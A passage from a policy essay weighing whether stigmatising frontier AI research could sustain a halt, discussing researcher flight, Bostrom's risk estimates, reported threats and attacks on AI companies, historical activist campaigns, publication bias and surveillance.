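Researchers who face disapproval can also move abroad. In 2014 German television showed undercover footage of monkeys in the laboratory of Nikos Logothetis, a leading neuroscientist in Tübingen. Logothetis and his colleagues received abuse and threats. Prosecutors later dropped a case over the treatment of the animals, but by then Logothetis had given up experiments on monkeys in Germany. In 2020 he announced a move to a new primate research centre in Shanghai, where he could continue such work.

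Frontier AI research would be harder to move abroad than research on monkeys, because the host country would need many advanced chips and a few countries control the supply. A move into the military at home may be more worrying. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI research from civilian companies into the military, with less openness and possibly less competent safety work. Soldiers and intelligence officers are used to doing things in secret that much of the public dislikes, so a taboo would probably restrain them less than it would restrain university scientists.

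Governments could close these gaps with a worldwide agreement that had no military exemption. But if the work could continue in fewer places, there would also be fewer places where anyone could restart it. Measures to stop people from working in secret or moving abroad would therefore make a mistaken taboo more likely to become permanent.

A taboo might also stop research that would make AI safe, since safety and capabilities research overlap. Something similar happened to research on psychedelic drugs. The 1971 United Nations convention that restricted LSD and psilocybin allowed scientific research, yet for about thirty years hardly any scientists studied the drugs' medical uses. The field's bad reputation discouraged funders, universities and ambitious young researchers, as did the strict licensing rules.

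This would matter for Bostrom's calculation. If safety research cut the risk by only 1% a year instead of 10%, the figure for a 20-year halt at an initial risk of 50% would fall from 813 years to 518, well below the 700 years for launching at once. On this measure, the halt would be worthwhile only if safety research cut the risk by nearly 5% a year. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after somebody has built an AGI but before its general release, when researchers can study the actual system. He would therefore build it fairly quickly and pause at that point, which a taboo on building would rule out.

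His plan assumes that people can keep a finished system contained while they study it, which is a big assumption after the break-ins of 2026. Stigma could also help safety research. Bostrom grants that calls for a pause might bring safety researchers more money, because funding them looks moderate by comparison. They would probably benefit most if campaigners clearly praised them, and suffer most if campaigners treated anyone who trained a neural network as an accomplice.

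### Threats and attacks

People who believe that a company is about to kill everyone may come to see violence against it as self-defence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI reportedly threatened its employees. Stop AI said it had alerted security staff at the big AI companies. PauseAI US, a separate group, condemned the threat and said its volunteers must sign a commitment to nonviolence.

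The most serious known attack came on 10 April 2026. Federal prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at a house and tried to set fire to a related business, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*. The house was the home of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt, and local prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He was allegedly carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to Local News Matters. He has pleaded not guilty. New details about his mental health emerged at a court appearance in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing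 Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so his beliefs about AI may be only part of the explanation.

Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and the police did not arrest him. That month another man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic employees. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes both incidents and reports that San Francisco police responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

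In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters had wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. The same month, Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, described threats against American officials who were deciding whether to allow data centres. Police had also arrested residents at public meetings, though an arrest at a noisy meeting is not evidence of violence.

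Advocates of a pause or halt quickly condemned the April attack. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned it and said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. Yudkowsky responded with an essay arguing for lawful force instead. San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

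The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI argues in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone and nobody would urge restraint. This is plausible, and a single case can't refute it. But a movement that persuades a very large number of people will also reach a few who are dangerous. Going by the September Quinnipiac poll, about 190 million American adults are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If one in ten million of them turned violent, there would be 19 attackers.

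Fear of extinction is also only one source of the anger. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security, found that much of the hostile commentary concerned wealth, jobs, electricity prices and officials who did not seem to care. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) also blame AI enthusiasts, because telling people that AI will inevitably upend their lives can make them desperate. A credible plan for a halt might calm some of these people by giving them reason to think ordinary politics could work.

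All of this happened before there was a taboo. The best evidence of what a deliberate campaign of stigma can lead to may be the case of Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. From 1999 activists pursued its banks, insurers, suppliers and customers, much as Geoffrey Miller imagines people doing to AI companies. Commercial banks dropped the company, and the Bank of England had to provide it with an account. Most of the protesters were peaceful, but some sent threats or damaged cars and homes, and in 2001 masked men beat the managing director with clubs. Courts later sent several organisers to prison for blackmail, and the company survived. The campaign shows that the pressure Miller describes can work surprisingly well against suppliers, and also that a minority may use violence in its name.

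### Whom to stigmatise

Campaigners who accept the need for stigma disagree about who should bear it. Company leaders are the obvious candidates, since they make the decisions and profit most, but shaming one leader may achieve little if the board can appoint another. There are also few enough of them for the public to know their names, which makes them easy to criticise but also to attack. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic avoided some of that danger by condemning the company's conduct.

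Investors would seem to be a safer target, because selling shares costs them little. But every seller needs a buyer, which weakens the tactic. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have estimated that selling the shares of disfavoured companies raises those companies' cost of capital too little to change what they do. AI laboratories may be more exposed than an oil company, because they need enormous amounts of new money and cannot fund themselves from profits alone. Even so, the November statement did not stop Anthropic's record share sale.

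Miller would go further and stigmatise the researchers, who are the scarcest input to AI development and cannot all leave a chief executive to take the criticism. But this stigma would drive out cautious researchers first, and those who had already lost their reputations would have less to lose by staying. It could also discourage employees of AI companies from reporting a secret project. They are the people most likely to do so, provided that they expect outsiders to welcome them.

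Condemning the work rather than the people who do it, as one participant suggested in reply to Miller, makes it easier for them to leave. Coxon's warning mattered largely because he had worked at the companies he denounced. A movement that treated former employees as permanently tainted would have lost its best witness. Forgiving everyone who leaves has a drawback too, since a researcher could make a fortune and then repent, but campaigners who want resignations should probably accept it.

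### What people would stop saying

A taboo discourages people from discussing the forbidden act as well as from doing it. Suppose half of all safety studies gave reassuring results and half alarming ones, but researchers published 90% of the alarming studies and only 30% of the reassuring ones, for fear of seeming to favour the forbidden work. Three-quarters of the published results would then be alarming. An official body that relied on them would keep the halt in place too long, even if its members were open-minded.

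Frightened researchers could also hide alarming results. If admitting that a medical AI had picked up general abilities might disgrace its makers, they would have a strong reason not to look for them. The treaty's system for reporting accidental discoveries depends on researchers expecting sympathy when they come forward.

The reaction to Bostrom's 2023 interview is a small example of how people treat someone who seems to change sides. AI enthusiasts announced that he regretted his work on AI's dangers, although he had spent most of the interview describing those dangers and had asked for more concern about them. Bensinger disagreed with him but was "extremely glad" that people worried about extinction were willing to raise such doubts in public. When Bostrom posted his 2026 paper on LessWrong, one sympathetic reader expected a bad reception because it broke a taboo there against saying how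 many living people a pause might harm. But many people argued with it at length. Disapproval on that forum evidently didn't prevent debate, but a taboo that could sustain a halt would have to be much stronger.

### Surveillance or no halt instead

Surveillance can do lasting harm too. Bostrom warns that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and existing AI makes that easier. In the past, a government that intercepted everyone's messages still needed analysts to read them. Bostrom said in the UnHerd interview that AI could now assess every citizen's political opinions at once, and that a regime with such tools might become impossible to overthrow. A halt would not take these tools away, since MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using existing models.

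A strong norm could spare people some of that, but neighbours and colleagues would then do some of the watching. Someone wrongly suspected of forbidden research would have no judge to appeal to and might lose a career over a misunderstanding about statistics. Still, neighbours cannot read everybody's messages, and they would find it much harder than a police force to seize power. For a halt of a few decades, most people would probably be safer with a strong professional norm than with inspectors monitoring every researcher's computer.

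Whether a taboo would be worse than no halt depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. If superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone, then lost careers, weaker science and even some violence would be small harms compared with the one prevented, and only a taboo that became permanent would do harm on a similar scale. If the risk is a few per cent, a taboo could easily do more damage than it prevents.

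A worse possibility than either is that campaigners create the stigma but governments never impose the halt. Careful researchers would leave, safety work would become disreputable, and the companies would keep building with the people who remained. Campaigners can reduce this danger by pressing for limits on chips before they try to shame researchers out of the field.
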